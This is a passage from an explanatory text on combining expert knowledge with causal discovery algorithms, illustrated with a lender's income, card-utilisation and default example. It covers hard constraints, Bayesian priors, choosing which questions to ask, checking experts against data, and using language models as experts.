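| Correction | Change in errors per variable | Change expected from the correction alone |
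|---|---|---|
| Require a true arrow | −0.072 | −0.056 |
| Forbid a false arrow | −0.033 | −0.047 |

Requiring an arrow helped about twice as much as forbidding one. A required arrow fixes the relation between two variables, whereas forbidding one direction still allows the opposite arrow or none. Forbidding arrows did help here, unlike in Constantinou and colleagues' experiments, because Chowdhury and colleagues forbade only arrows that the algorithm had drawn. Adding knowledge about relations the algorithm had already got right made no measurable difference.

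Neither result differed significantly from the expected one, so corrections did not spread on average. This surprised the researchers and seems to conflict with the lender's example, where one answer settled two arrows. They note that their expected graphs could contain loops, which makes the comparison imperfect. A more important reason for the difference may be that they used equations that allow an algorithm, in principle, to work out every arrow from the data they generate. In the lender's case, the second arrow followed from the first because the data had left both open.

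Chowdhury and colleagues also ran NOTEARS on 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human cells, for which biologists largely accept a graph with 20 arrows. Each arrow they supplied raised the share of true arrows found by two percentage points on average. Two percent of 20 arrows is only 0.4 of an arrow, so NOTEARS either had already found some of the supplied arrows or lost other true ones when these were added.

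Both studies used only correct knowledge, which makes constraints look more useful than they would if experts made mistakes. Constantinou and colleagues note an opposite effect, which is that algorithms do better on generated data than on real data and so need less help. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and neither study tested what happens when a credit officer gets the direction of an arrow wrong.

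Lin and colleagues object that fixed constraints hide experts' uncertainty and disagreements. Once the data scientist has entered U→D, the software treats it the same way whether the officer was certain or guessing. A bank should therefore keep fixed constraints for facts it can prove, such as the date on which it recorded a customer's income or the formula that calculates utilisation from the credit limit. If a debt collector has a hunch that card debt causes people to lose their jobs, it is better to enter it as a weighted belief, which the data can still overturn.

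## Entering knowledge as weighted beliefs

To enter a hunch like the debt collector's as a weighted belief, the data scientist gives each candidate graph a probability before looking at the data, called the prior, and then updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(graph | data) ∝ P(data | graph) × P(graph).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the graph after seeing the data. The first term on the right measures how well the graph fits the data, and the second is the prior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each graph's product by the total over all graphs gives probabilities that add up to one. A fixed constraint is the extreme case in which some graphs have a prior of zero, so their posterior is also zero regardless of the data.

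*Learning Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering, 1995) is the standard account of this approach. It builds on Bayesian methods from a few years earlier and shows how to combine a person's knowledge with a database.

### Updating on an expert's answers

Suppose the lender starts with no preference among the three graphs that fit its table, so each has a probability of 1/3. The data scientist asks a credit officer which way the arrow between income and utilisation points. The officer gets such questions right 80% of the time and answers "I→U". The chance of this answer is 80% if I→U→D is the true graph and 20% if either of the others is. Multiplying these chances by the priors gives 0.267, 0.067 and 0.067, which add up to 0.4, so the probability of I→U→D rises to 0.267/0.4, or 2/3. If a second, equally reliable expert independently gives the same answer, it rises to 8/9.

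| | I→U→D | I←U→D | I←U←D | Expected default rate if every borrower had low utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7.0% |
| After one "I→U" | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 6.0% |
| After two | 8/9 | 1/18 | 1/18 | 5.3% |

The last column averages the graphs' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, so the lender can make a forecast without picking one graph. Heckerman and colleagues recommend the same kind of averaging, although with many variables it is possible only for a small set of the most probable graphs.

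The calculation depends on how reliable the experts really are. If they are right only 60% of the time, two matching answers should raise I→U→D to 53%, not 89%.

### What more data can correct

The fit to the data does not affect the table above because it is the same for every graph in an equivalence class. Heckerman and colleagues call this property likelihood equivalence. They consider it necessary when arrows only summarise probabilities and "often reasonable" when arrows stand for causes. *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (Bazaluk, de Souza da Silva and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about likelihood-based scores such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Under such a score, data on a million more borrowers would leave I→U→D at 8/9, even if both experts were wrong.

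In this respect a weighted belief is no safer than a fixed constraint, but it is safer if the lender later gets a different kind of evidence. Suppose an expert wrongly says "D→U", which puts the probability of I←U←D at 67%. The lender then picks 60 high-utilisation borrowers at random and brings their utilisation down. Three of them default, which is the 5% expected if utilisation affects default. If it didn't, about 20% should have defaulted, and the result would have been about 280 times less likely. The probability of I←U←D therefore falls to 0.7%. It would have stayed at 100% if the data scientist had entered D→U as a fixed constraint.

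Ordinary data can also correct beliefs about which variables are linked. Suppose a branch manager is 99.9% sure that utilisation and default are unrelated. BIC gives a quick estimate of the evidence for a link. The estimate is the improvement in fit from adding the link, on a logarithmic scale, minus ½ ln n for each extra quantity to estimate, where n is the number of borrowers. With the 1,000 borrowers in the original table, this comes to 27.25 − 3.45 = 23.8, or odds of about 20 billion to one in favour of a link, so the manager's initial confidence hardly matters. With 200 borrowers in the same proportions, it comes to 5.45 − 2.65 = 2.8, or about 16 to one, and the manager should still be about 98% sure that there is no link.

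The same method can remove a false arrow that comes from an officer's truthful "yes". An officer who is 90% sure that income affects default may be thinking of the effect through utilisation. If the data scientist enters this as a 90% belief in a direct arrow, the data on 1,000 borrowers favour leaving the arrow out by about 1,000 to one, because it adds two quantities to estimate without improving the fit. The belief then drops to about 1%.

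### How many borrowers an opinion is worth

Experts also have beliefs about the probabilities in a graph. In Heckerman and colleagues' method, the user builds one complete network with probabilities, called the prior network, and says how many cases of data it should count as. This number is called the equivalent sample size.

Suppose that in the credit officer's prior network, 40% of borrowers have high utilisation and 30% of those borrowers default. If the officer's experience is worth 100 borrowers, the software adds 40 imaginary high-utilisation borrowers, 12 of them defaulters, to the 400 real ones, 80 of whom defaulted. The estimated default rate is then 92/440, or 21%. If the officer's experience is worth 1,000 borrowers, the estimate is 200/800, or 25%. The number of borrowers that the experience is worth also affects which graph the software chooses. An earlier version of *Learning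 Bayesian Networks* compares this number to a gain control, because with a smaller number the software moves more quickly to graphs that differ from the prior network.

A single number for the whole network is easy to use but crude because, as Heckerman and colleagues point out, someone may know more about one part of a domain than another. An officer who has seen thousands of customers max out their cards but only a handful go through a divorce would want to give the two parts different weights. The paper suggests ways to relax the assumption that the expert knows every part equally well.

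To illustrate the method, the researchers generated 10,000 cases from Alarm, a medical graph, and combined them with a hypothetical user's prior network that contained many wrong arrows. The resulting graph was much closer to Alarm than the user's network was. A firm with a few hundred cases should expect the data to correct fewer errors in its prior network.

### Choosing the next question

Experts' time is limited, so it makes sense to ask the most informative questions first. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

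H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Three equally likely graphs have an entropy of 1.585 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which the answer should reduce this on average, and there is a convenient way to calculate it:

expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | graph).

The first term is the uncertainty about what the expert will say. The second is the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if the data scientist knew the true graph, because experts make mistakes.

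When each of the three graphs has probability 1/3, a perfect expert asked about income and utilisation would say "I→U" with probability 1/3. The entropy of that answer is 0.918 bits, and since the expert never makes mistakes, the gain is also 0.918 bits. The 80% expert would say "I→U" with probability 0.4. The entropy is then 0.971 bits, but 0.722 of those bits come from the expert's unreliability, so the gain is 0.249 bits, roughly a quarter of the perfect expert's. Asking either expert whether income directly affects default would gain nothing, since it doesn't in any of the three graphs.

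After one officer answers "I→U", the best next step may be to ask a second, independent expert the same question. This gains another 0.249 bits, while a question about utilisation and default gains 0.159. If only the first officer is available, asking again would produce the same answer, so the question about utilisation and default is better.

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the graph as equally important, but a bank usually has a decision to make. At the start, a question about either arrow gains 0.249 bits, but only the arrow between utilisation and default matters for the £40,000 programme to lower utilisation. The programme is profitable on average if the probability of I←U←D is below 56%. A single answer about income and utilisation can raise that probability to at most 44%, so the bank would go ahead whatever the answer. An answer of "D→U" to the question about utilisation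 and default would raise it to 67%, and the bank would cancel the programme. Being able to cancel raises the bank's expected profit from £20,000 to £24,000, so that question is worth £4,000 and the one about income is worth nothing.

### Causal Preference Elicitation

*Causal Preference Elicitation*, by Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, turns these ideas into CaPE, a method for larger graphs. CaPE starts with a sample of plausible graphs from a discovery algorithm. It then repeatedly picks a pair of variables, asks an expert about them and updates the probabilities of the graphs.

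CaPE predicts the expert's answer (an arrow in either direction, or none) in two stages, first whether the expert sees a link and then which direction the expert gives it:

P(link) = σ(β₁ × a) and P(direction | link) = σ(β₂ × d), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Here a is the logarithmic strength of the stronger of the two possible arrows in a candidate graph, and d is the difference between the two. The expert is therefore more likely to notice strong effects than weak ones, which seems realistic. Higher values of β₁ and β₂ represent a more reliable expert.

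There are far too many graphs to update all of them, so CaPE works with a few hundred or a few thousand, known as particles. Suppose the lender has 300 particles, 100 for each of its three graphs. After two answers of "I→U" from 80% experts, the 100 copies of I→U→D hold 8/9 of the total weight. The effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 300 to 126. When this size is below a threshold, such as half the original number, the software draws 300 new particles in proportion to the weights, so about 267 of them will be copies of I→U→D. To restore some variety, it then tries small random changes to the copies, such as adding or reversing an arrow. It rejects any change that creates a loop and usually rejects those that fit the data and the answers worse.

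To save computing time, CaPE first picks out the pairs whose arrows are most uncertain. It then asks about the one with the highest expected information gain.

The researchers simulated every expert in their tests. The first test used random graphs with 20 variables and started from altered copies of the true graph. CaPE did better than asking random questions, asking about the most uncertain pair, or following a fixed list of questions. However, the simulated expert was close to perfect, and with the published settings it would overlook even the weakest arrow only about once in ten million questions. The test also ran for 190 questions, enough to ask about every pair of variables, so the meaningful result is how quickly CaPE improved, not its final score.

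The second test used 853 measurements of 11 signalling proteins in human immune cells, part of the dataset that Chowdhury and colleagues used. The simulated expert answered from a published reference graph with 17 arrows. The table shows the average number of differences from that graph, which started at about 28.8.

| Questions asked | Highest information gain | Most uncertain pair | Random pair |
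|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| 40 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 17.3 |

The choice of question made no real difference for the first ten. After 20 questions, CaPE had got almost as far as random questions did after 40, so choosing well roughly halved the number of questions needed. At 40, the advantage was smaller and less certain, because results varied by about three differences from run to run. By then the expert had answered enough questions to cover most of the 55 pairs.

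The final graphs were still poor. An empty graph would differ from the reference in only 17 places, so by this measure the method did no better after 40 random questions than if it had drawn no arrows. The F1 score was more favorable, rising from about 0.22 to 0.60 with CaPE's questions. A likely reason for the remaining errors is that 500 particles can cover very little of the more than 10²² possible graphs. Results improved when the researchers started from better particles, drawn from a neural network trained to produce graphs that fit the data.

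The third test involved 50 genes in human leukaemia cells. This time the expert's answers came from experiments that disturbed one gene at a time. Every method got slightly worse during the first few questions, but CaPE was clearly ahead of the alternatives after 100 of the 200. The strategy of asking about the most uncertain pair performed increasingly badly.

This test has a flaw that a bank could easily repeat. Disturbing a gene shows that it affects another gene, directly or indirectly, but CaPE treats the expert's answer as being about a direct arrow. The same mistake leads to the false arrow from income to default. It didn't hurt CaPE's results here because the researchers scored the graphs against the same list of direct and indirect effects that the expert's answers came from.

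CaPE also assumes its expert has a certain level of reliability, and the researchers tested it with that assumption wrong. They reversed 15% of the expert's arrows in one version, replaced 20% of them with "no arrow" in another, and made the expert much less reliable in others. CaPE still performed better than the alternatives or about as well. The result with missing arrows is encouraging because people who don't know an answer often leave the link blank. But even the expert labelled "very noisy" would notice between 83% and 94% of the true arrows, and many real experts would do worse. The researchers acknowledge that real experts may share errors or be systematically overconfident. They prove that CaPE's beliefs converge on the truth if experts are right more often than they give any particular wrong answer, but the proof requires asking about every doubtful pair infinitely often.

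CaPE assumes that the data contain all common causes. Bazaluk and colleagues drop this assumption. Their graphs have the same kinds of arrow as FCI's, so the expert can give a fourth answer, that only a hidden common cause links the two variables. The search is larger, because six variables allow an estimated 130 million of these graphs, compared with about 3.8 million acyclic graphs. They report accurate graphs after fewer than four answers, again without human experts.

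### When one graph doesn't fit everyone

Experts may disagree, or decline to commit, because different borrowers have different causal graphs. Low income may lead to heavy card use among salaried customers, while among the self-employed, heavy card use may come first and lower their income, because interest payments reduce business earnings. A single graph for both groups would be wrong about one of them. An officer who is 50% sure of I→U may still know exactly which customers it applies to.

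*Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* describes a method for such mixtures. The user chooses the number of groups. The software estimates how likely each case is to belong to each group, fits a set of graphs to every group, and repeats both steps. During this process, it asks the expert, for each group, about the arrows with the highest expected information gain. Before answering, the expert has to look at the groups to see which is which.

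The expert answers with a probability that the arrow exists. The software converts this into a number of imaginary experiments that all gave the same result. For answers above 50%, the number in the paper's simulations is

n = (18p − 9) / (1 − p), rounded down.

| Expert's probability for the arrow | Imaginary experiments in favour |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4 |
| 80% | 27 |
| 90% | 72 |
| 99% | 882 |

These numbers are surprisingly large. Each imaginary experiment multiplies a candidate's weight by the probability the candidate assigns to the arrow. If that probability is one half, 27 experiments reduce the weight by a factor of about 134 million. In the lender's example, an expert's 80% answer changed the odds by a factor of four. The method compensates by applying an 80% answer to only about 80% of the candidates and ignoring it in the rest. Where the answer is applied, it works almost like a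 fixed constraint, and the expert's uncertainty determines how many candidates it applies to.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data with 20 variables and 100 cases, split between two graphs. A method that looks for a single graph could not describe the data well. The mixture method separated the groups well and found better graphs with a simulated expert's help. The expert was 90% reliable by default. When the researchers lowered this to 50%, giving the expert's answers more weight made the graphs worse. With a highly reliable expert, the weight made little difference. A bank that is unsure how reliable its experts are should therefore give their answers a low weight, since this would make little difference if the experts turned out to be highly reliable.

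To compare weighted beliefs with fixed constraints, the researchers also rounded the expert's probabilities to yes or no and gave them to a different algorithm, which accepts only fixed constraints.

| | Errors with no answers | Errors after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random graphs, weighted beliefs | 51 | 38 |
| Random graphs, fixed constraints | 59 | 51 |
| Graphs with a few highly connected variables, weighted beliefs | 34 | 25 |
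| Graphs with a few highly connected variables, fixed constraints | 83 | 55 |

The paper takes this as evidence that yes-or-no answers lose important nuances. But the two algorithms already differed before the expert gave any input, and on the second kind of graph the fixed constraints removed more errors (28 versus 9). Determining which way of entering knowledge is better would require testing both in the same algorithm.

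The only real data in the paper come from a breast cancer database with 569 cases, 30 measurements per case and two diagnoses. The researchers hid the diagnoses and tested whether the method could recover the two groups. With the expert's help, it did so more accurately than the other methods that had no access to the diagnoses. Without that help, it did about as well as an ordinary clustering method. The expert was again simulated. The researchers created it by separating half of the cases by diagnosis and running a discovery algorithm on each group. The expert's answers therefore contained information about how the diagnoses differ, which the method was supposed to work out. Nobody knows the true causal graphs for these data, so the researchers measured the accuracy of the method's graphs against those used by the simulated expert.

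## Checking experts against the data

To treat an expert's answers as weighted beliefs, a data scientist has to estimate how often the expert is right, which a bank rarely knows. Three newer methods don't need this estimate in advance. One uses the data to choose which questions to ask the expert, another lets the expert influence only the order of the statistical tests, and the third learns from solved cases when to trust the expert.

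### Letting the data choose the questions

Ankan and Textor compare a graph with the data one pair of variables at a time. If a graph has no arrow between two variables, they should be independent among cases that share the same values of both variables' direct causes. An association that remains points to a missing arrow. If the graph does have an arrow but no association remains, the arrow is surplus. The procedure is a loop:

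1. For every pair of variables, the software measures the association that remains when it holds their other direct causes fixed.
2. It removes arrows between pairs that have no association left.
3. It ranks the missing arrows by how much each would improve the fit of the whole graph, and asks the expert which way the top one points. The expert can also reject the arrow.
4. It adds the expert's arrow and starts again, until no pair without an arrow has a noticeable association left.

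The measure of fit is the total association that the graph leaves unexplained:

remaining association = Σ |association of X and Y given the direct causes of both|, summed over all pairs without an arrow.

The table follows the loop through the lender's original 1,000 borrowers, with correlation as the measure of association.

| Graph so far | Income and utilisation | Utilisation and default | Income and default | Total |
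|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 0.408 | 0.235 | 0.096 | 0.739 |
| I→U | linked | 0.215 | 0.096 | 0.311 |
| I→U→D | linked | linked | 0 | 0 |

The credit officer answers two questions and is never asked whether income affects default. If an analyst asked about every pair of variables, the officer would truthfully answer "yes" to that question, and the analyst would draw a false arrow in the causal graph.

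The loop works less well when the officer gives a wrong answer. Suppose the officer gets the first arrow right but then says that default drives utilisation, which gives I→U←D. Income and default have no direct causes in this graph, so their correlation of 0.096 is unexplained, and with 1,000 borrowers it is too large to put down to chance. The software detects this problem but treats it as a missing arrow between income and default. If the officer now says that income affects default, thinking of customers on low incomes who ran up their cards, the software adds a false arrow. Every pair is then linked, so the remaining association is zero and the loop stops with one arrow reversed and one false arrow added. Rejecting the extra arrow is better, because the unexplained 0.096 then stays on record as a warning.

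Ankan and Textor tested the loop with a simulated expert who gives the right answer with a set probability and otherwise picks at random from three answers: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. When the set probability is one half, the expert is right

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

of the time, since a third of the random answers are right by luck. From about this level of accuracy, the loop produced better graphs than fully automatic algorithms did. Two in three is not a demanding standard, given that pure guessing would achieve one in three. But the simulated expert's mistakes are random, while credit officers tend to share theirs. The automatic algorithms were also at a disadvantage, because data alone often can't settle the direction of an arrow.

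Ankan and Textor warn about overfitting, which means fitting a graph to chance patterns in one dataset. The loop runs many tests on the same data, so some chance associations will lead to arrows. A low remaining association doesn't rule out overfitting, since a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables always has a remaining association of zero. They also assume there are no hidden common causes. If an unrecorded illness both lowers income and raises card spending, the software will keep prompting the expert for the direction of the arrow between income and utilisation, and either direction could be wrong. In Bazaluk and colleagues' method, the expert can at least answer that a hidden cause is responsible.

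### Testing a finished graph

A bank can run the same kind of test on a graph that its experts have already finished, but it is hard to decide how many failures are too many. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) examined three graphs that they had good reason to believe. The data contradicted 8% of the independences implied by a graph of signalling proteins, 22% for a graph of cloud-computing services and 50% for a graph of what determines a car's fuel consumption. Even if a graph is correct, tests at the customary threshold should contradict about 5% of its independences, so a bank that insisted on 5% would have rejected all three graphs. Hidden common causes can raise the percentage, and so can tests that reject independence too readily.

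Eulig and colleagues therefore compare the expert's graph with shuffled versions of itself. They keep the pattern of arrows but assign the variable names at random, then count how many of each version's implied independences don't hold in the data. If more than 5% of the shuffled graphs do at least as well as the expert's, they consider the expert's graph falsified. The test falsified none of the three believable graphs.

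The researchers then simulated experts who knew the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On the three real datasets, the test on average rejected the graphs of experts who knew 80% of the variables or fewer. On simulated data, with a stricter 1% threshold for passing, it rejected the graphs of experts who knew 60% or fewer. The test is surprisingly sensitive, given that a graph only has to beat random relabelling to pass. Even so, Eulig and colleagues call a graph that passes "corroborated (but not verified)".

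They also caution against testing a graph on the same independences an algorithm used to build it. The same objection applies to graphs from Ankan and Textor's loop, which keeps adding arrows until the graph passes the tests. A bank that wants to use both methods should set aside some borrowers' data before it starts and test the finished graph on that data.

Some expert errors can be found without any data. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility*, check whether an expert's answers about pairs of variables could all be true together. Suppose an officer says that income affects utilisation and that utilisation affects default, but denies that income affects default. Unless two effects happen to cancel, at least one of these answers must be wrong. Jahn and Janzing estimate the smallest number of changes that would make the answers consistent.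 In their simulations, this estimate was usually close to the number of errors they had introduced, although it was too high for large or dense graphs. A bank could run this check during an elicitation session, while the officer can still explain the answers, but it would miss wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

### Letting the expert set the order of the tests

In Guess2Graph, which Hiremath and colleagues published in final form in 2026, the expert draws a guess at the graph, and the software uses it only to decide which tests to run first. The tests alone decide which lines to delete. Hiremath and colleagues set three criteria for using an unreliable expert:

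1. With enough data, the algorithm finds the right answer however bad the expert is.
2. With limited data, a better expert leads to a better result.
3. Above some level of accuracy, using the expert is on average no worse than not using one.

The order of testing matters because the PC algorithm tests each pair while holding different sets of its current neighbours fixed, and deletes the line as soon as one test finds independence. A true line with many neighbours therefore has to survive many tests. If it has three other neighbours, there are eight sets to try, counting the empty one. If each test had an independent 5% chance of a wrong deletion, the line would disappear 34% of the time. With one neighbour fewer, there are four sets, and the risk falls to 19%. It therefore helps to start with the lines the expert thinks are false, because each correct deletion leaves the true lines with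 fewer neighbours.

Hiremath and colleagues built two versions. PC-Guess keeps PC's usual rounds, with no variables held fixed, then one, then two. A false line that disappears only when two variables are held fixed therefore stays until the third round, even if the expert spotted it immediately. gPC-Guess drops the rounds and tests each pair with sets of fixed variables of every size before moving to the next pair. This makes better use of a good guess, but a bad guess leads to more tests with large sets, and those tests are less reliable.

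Both versions provably meet the first criterion. gPC-Guess also provably meets the other two, with a threshold of 50% accuracy in judging whether a pair has a line. For PC-Guess, the proof of those two covers only one round at a time. The proofs assume that the expert makes independent mistakes and is equally accurate on every pair. A fraud analyst who knows a lot about stolen cards but little about job loss would be more accurate on some pairs than on others.

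In tests with only 100 cases from random 20-variable graphs and the protein data, accurate experts improved the result by up to 5% for PC-Guess and up to 30% for gPC-Guess. The 30% gain is relative to gPC-Guess with random guesses, not ordinary PC. With experts who were wrong more often than right, the F1 score dropped by about 8%. On the random graphs, gPC-Guess was the most accurate method only when the expert was right about at least 70% of pairs. A bank with a mediocre expert might do better with PC-Guess.

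These scores also measure only which variables have a line between them, not which way the arrows point. Guess2Graph would not have prevented the lender's mistake with 200 borrowers. Whatever the expert guesses, both versions run the faulty test, which compares income and default with nothing held fixed, before they try holding utilisation fixed. They would be right to delete the line between income and default, but they would do so because of the faulty test, and would then draw the same false collider that three tiers were enough to prevent.

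Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025), in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, make similar use of experts in an algorithm that adds and removes arrows to improve a score. They prove that, given unlimited data, such a search reaches the right equivalence class from any starting graph, whichever improving step it takes. The software can therefore use the expert's required and forbidden arrows to choose which additions to try first. It adds a wrong arrow only if doing so improves the score, and it can delete the arrow later. In their simulations, this method corrected wrong assumptions more reliably than starting the standard version of the algorithm from the same assumptions.

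### Which priors lose the guarantee

Hiremath and colleagues claim that fixed constraints and soft priors, which include weighted beliefs, both fail the first criterion. They are right about fixed constraints. In their example, one variable causes three others, and an expert wrongly declares that it has no links. PC then never checks whether holding that variable fixed removes the associations among the other three, so it leaves lines between all of them. The result contains three false lines and none of the three true ones, and more data would not change it.

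If an expert's opinion is a genuine prior, adding a term for it to a score for the data is Bayes' rule in logarithms, which turn products into sums. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects to this addition on the grounds that the two terms belong to "different probability spaces", but that objection is too broad for soft priors.

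Wu and colleagues also object that the prior term doesn't depend on the sample size, so the data may outweigh it, but the first criterion requires exactly that. Their objection is more convincing for methods that turn an expert's answer into an arbitrary number of points, since nobody can say how much evidence those points represent. Even then, a growing dataset eventually outweighs a fixed number of points.

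Whether the guarantee survives depends on the kind of prior:

| Kind of prior | Can enough data overrule it? |
|---|---|
| Every graph has a fixed probability above zero | Yes, except among equivalent graphs |
| The true graph has a probability of zero | No |
| The expert's weight grows in step with the dataset | Not always |
| The expert's opinion shifts a test's threshold by a fixed amount | Yes, if the test's own errors vanish as data accumulate |

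A bank could create a prior of the third kind by accident, for example by always counting its experts' experience as equal to the number of borrowers in the dataset. Ten times as much data would then give the experts ten times as much weight, so adding data would never reduce the effect of their mistakes.

The last row concerns methods that subtract an amount from a test statistic when an expert believes two variables are unrelated. Hiremath and colleagues point out that a 5% threshold then no longer gives a 5% error rate, which is a good reason to distrust such tests on a few hundred cases. As the sample grows, however, the statistic for a real association increases without limit, so subtracting a fixed amount eventually makes no difference. A test at a constant 5% threshold keeps making false discoveries with or without an expert, and the proof for Guess2Graph itself assumes tests whose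 errors vanish as the sample grows.

A prior about indirect effects usually can't be scored one variable at a time, so the search may not find the best-scoring graph, even if that graph is right.

The guarantee that enough data will correct an expert's error is also of limited use with a small sample. Suppose an expert wrongly believes in a direct arrow from income to default at odds of a million to one. Under BIC, the evidence against the arrow is roughly n to one for n borrowers, so the lender would need about a million borrowers to reach even odds. For a lender with 1,000 borrowers, the realism of the expert's stated confidence matters more than the eventual correction of the error.

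### Learning when to defer

An expert may be reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others. In *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to choose between an expert's answer and an algorithm's. They start with pairs of variables whose causal direction is known and collect two answers for each pair, one from an expert who reads a description of the variables and one from an algorithm that uses only their numerical values. When the answers disagree, one of them must be right, and the classifier learns to predict which from the description. It can then choose between the two answers for a new pair.

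The researchers used the Tübingen pairs, a standard collection of real cause-and-effect pairs. One example pairs an abalone's height with the number of rings in its shell, which shows its age. They sorted 102 pairs into five fields, trained on half and tested on the rest. The algorithms (LiNGAM, bQCD and RECI) look for asymmetries between cause and effect, because two variables alone have no conditional independences to test. One simulated expert was right 95% of the time in biology, economics and physics, and 5% of the time in medicine and climate science.

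| Algorithm | Algorithm alone | Expert alone | Learned choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | 44.2% | 53.5% | 67.6% | 48.4% |
| bQCD | 69.2% | 53.5% | 79.5% | 63.2% |
| RECI | 65.4% | 53.5% | 87.3% | 59.3% |

The learned method for choosing between the two sources outperformed both of them every time. Choosing at random did not, so the gain comes from learning when to rely on each source. For 12 of the 13 simulated experts, the classifier deferred more often in every field where the expert was strong than in any field where the expert was weak.

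These experts are unusually easy to learn about because someone who is wrong about medicine 95% of the time is nearly as informative as someone who is right 95% of the time. Clivio and colleagues also tested less extreme experts, who were right 80% of the time in their strong fields and 20% in their weak ones, and the learned choice still scored between 65% and 82%. The gains were mostly smaller with language models as experts, which were right more than half the time in every field.

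The classifiers learned from only 11 to 36 disagreements each. That is encouraging for a bank, which will have few solved cases, but those cases have to resemble the questions it wants answered. If the bank's experiments were all about credit limits, it would learn little from them about whether to believe an officer on divorce. Every pair in the study also had a cause and an effect, so the classifiers weren't tested on unrelated variables. Clivio and colleagues outline, but haven't tested, an extension to larger graphs, in which the software chooses between expert and algorithm for each pair and then combines the answers into a causal order.

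### Errors that the data cannot expose

No independence test can detect a reversed arrow if the resulting graph belongs to the same equivalence class as the true one. For example, the association between I and D after conditioning on U is zero in I→U→D, I←U→D and I←U←D, so Ankan and Textor's loop would stop at any of the three. Guess2Graph leaves such arrows undirected, and someone still has to supply the directions.

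Eulig and colleagues measure a graph's exposure to this problem by counting how many of its shuffled versions are equivalent to it. The lender's graph has six versions, and two of them, I→U→D and I←U←D, are equivalent. A third of the shuffled graphs therefore fit the data as well as the true one, so the test can't distinguish the true graph from a random one at the 5% level. The test can support a chain only if it has at least five variables. A five-variable chain has 120 versions, of which only two are equivalent. But one of those two is the chain with every arrow reversed, which passes whenever the true graph does.

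Learning to defer can sometimes detect a reversed causal arrow, because it scores the expert on cases with known answers and uses algorithms that exploit asymmetries. Its success then depends on the new question resembling those cases, or on the algorithm's assumptions about the form of the equations. Independence tests on the lender's three columns can't confirm either one.

An officer who believes that default drives utilisation, and that utilisation drives income, would therefore pass both the loop and the check for consistent answers, and the shuffling test is inconclusive on a graph this small. Data on more borrowers would not help, but the date of each utilisation reading or a small randomised trial could. A bank that shows its regulator a graph "validated against data" should mark which arrows the data could have contradicted and which rest on an expert's judgement.

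## Using language models in place of experts

A language model, which is software trained to predict text, may supply some of the judgements behind a causal graph in place of an expert. A graph with 50 variables has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and a credit officer who spent two minutes on each would need about 41 hours. A language model can assess them all within a day. Its training text contains far more about debt than any officer has read, but nothing about how customers of the officer's own bank behave. The training text may also contain the answers to the tests that researchers use to measure the model's accuracy.

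### How researchers ask

The simplest way to prompt a model is to name two variables and ask whether one affects the other, but the names often contain too little information. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's F1 score on a six-variable graph from the food industry was 0.07 without descriptions of the variables and 0.72 with them. A bank whose utilisation field is called UTL_3M should expect the same problem. Some researchers also supply documents. In *CausalFusion*, Casadei, Bhaduri and colleagues give the model notes on the business and the manual for the software that tests its graphs.

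Language models' answers vary from run to run, so researchers usually repeat the question. Batool and colleagues ask about every pair in both directions ten times and accept an answer if it appears in at least seven runs. For 50 variables, this produces 24,500 answers. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, put all the variables into one prompt and ask for two lists, one of directions that must hold and one of directions that cannot. They run the prompt five times and keep only the entries that appear in all five answers.

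Repetition removes random errors but not consistent ones. Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-by-Step Causality*, therefore argue with the model. They prompt it to answer as a panel of specialists, then have three hostile personas (a contrarian, a deceiver and a "hater") make the opposite case, and ask again. If m is the share of first answers in the majority, and mⱼ is the share that still agree with that majority after persona j has objected, then

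confidence = (2m − 1) × (1 − average of |mⱼ − m| / m).

Suppose nine of ten answers say that income affects utilisation, and nine, six and three still do after the first, second and third objections, respectively. The confidence is 0.8 × 2/3, or 53%. This measures how hard it is to change the model's answer, so a mistake that many web pages repeat could score very well.

Ding and colleagues prove that a large enough panel is almost always right if its members make independent mistakes and are each right more than half the time. But the same model plays every specialist, so the specialists are likely to share mistakes. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small, now dated model, the method averaged 31 wrong arrows, compared with 52 from asking once about each pair.

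### Benchmark graphs in the training text

Researchers usually test these methods on a few published graphs, which a model may have memorized. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a graph's name and a list of its variables, and asked for the arrows. It reproduced the Asia, Cancer and Earthquake graphs perfectly but scored 0.44 on Child, which has 20 variables.

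They then ran the same recall test on four graphs from papers published after the model's training had ended, and the model scored zero. A method that works through the variables one after another scored 0.93 on Asia but only 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. Some of that drop may be due to considerable disagreement among the five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph. Still, 0.54 is well above zero, which suggests that the model had some useful knowledge besides the memorised graphs. Memorisation remains a problem in models newer than GPT-4. *Causal Ensemble Agent* reports that GPT-5.5 made no mistakes when asked directly for the Asia graph, and suggests that the model had seen the answer.

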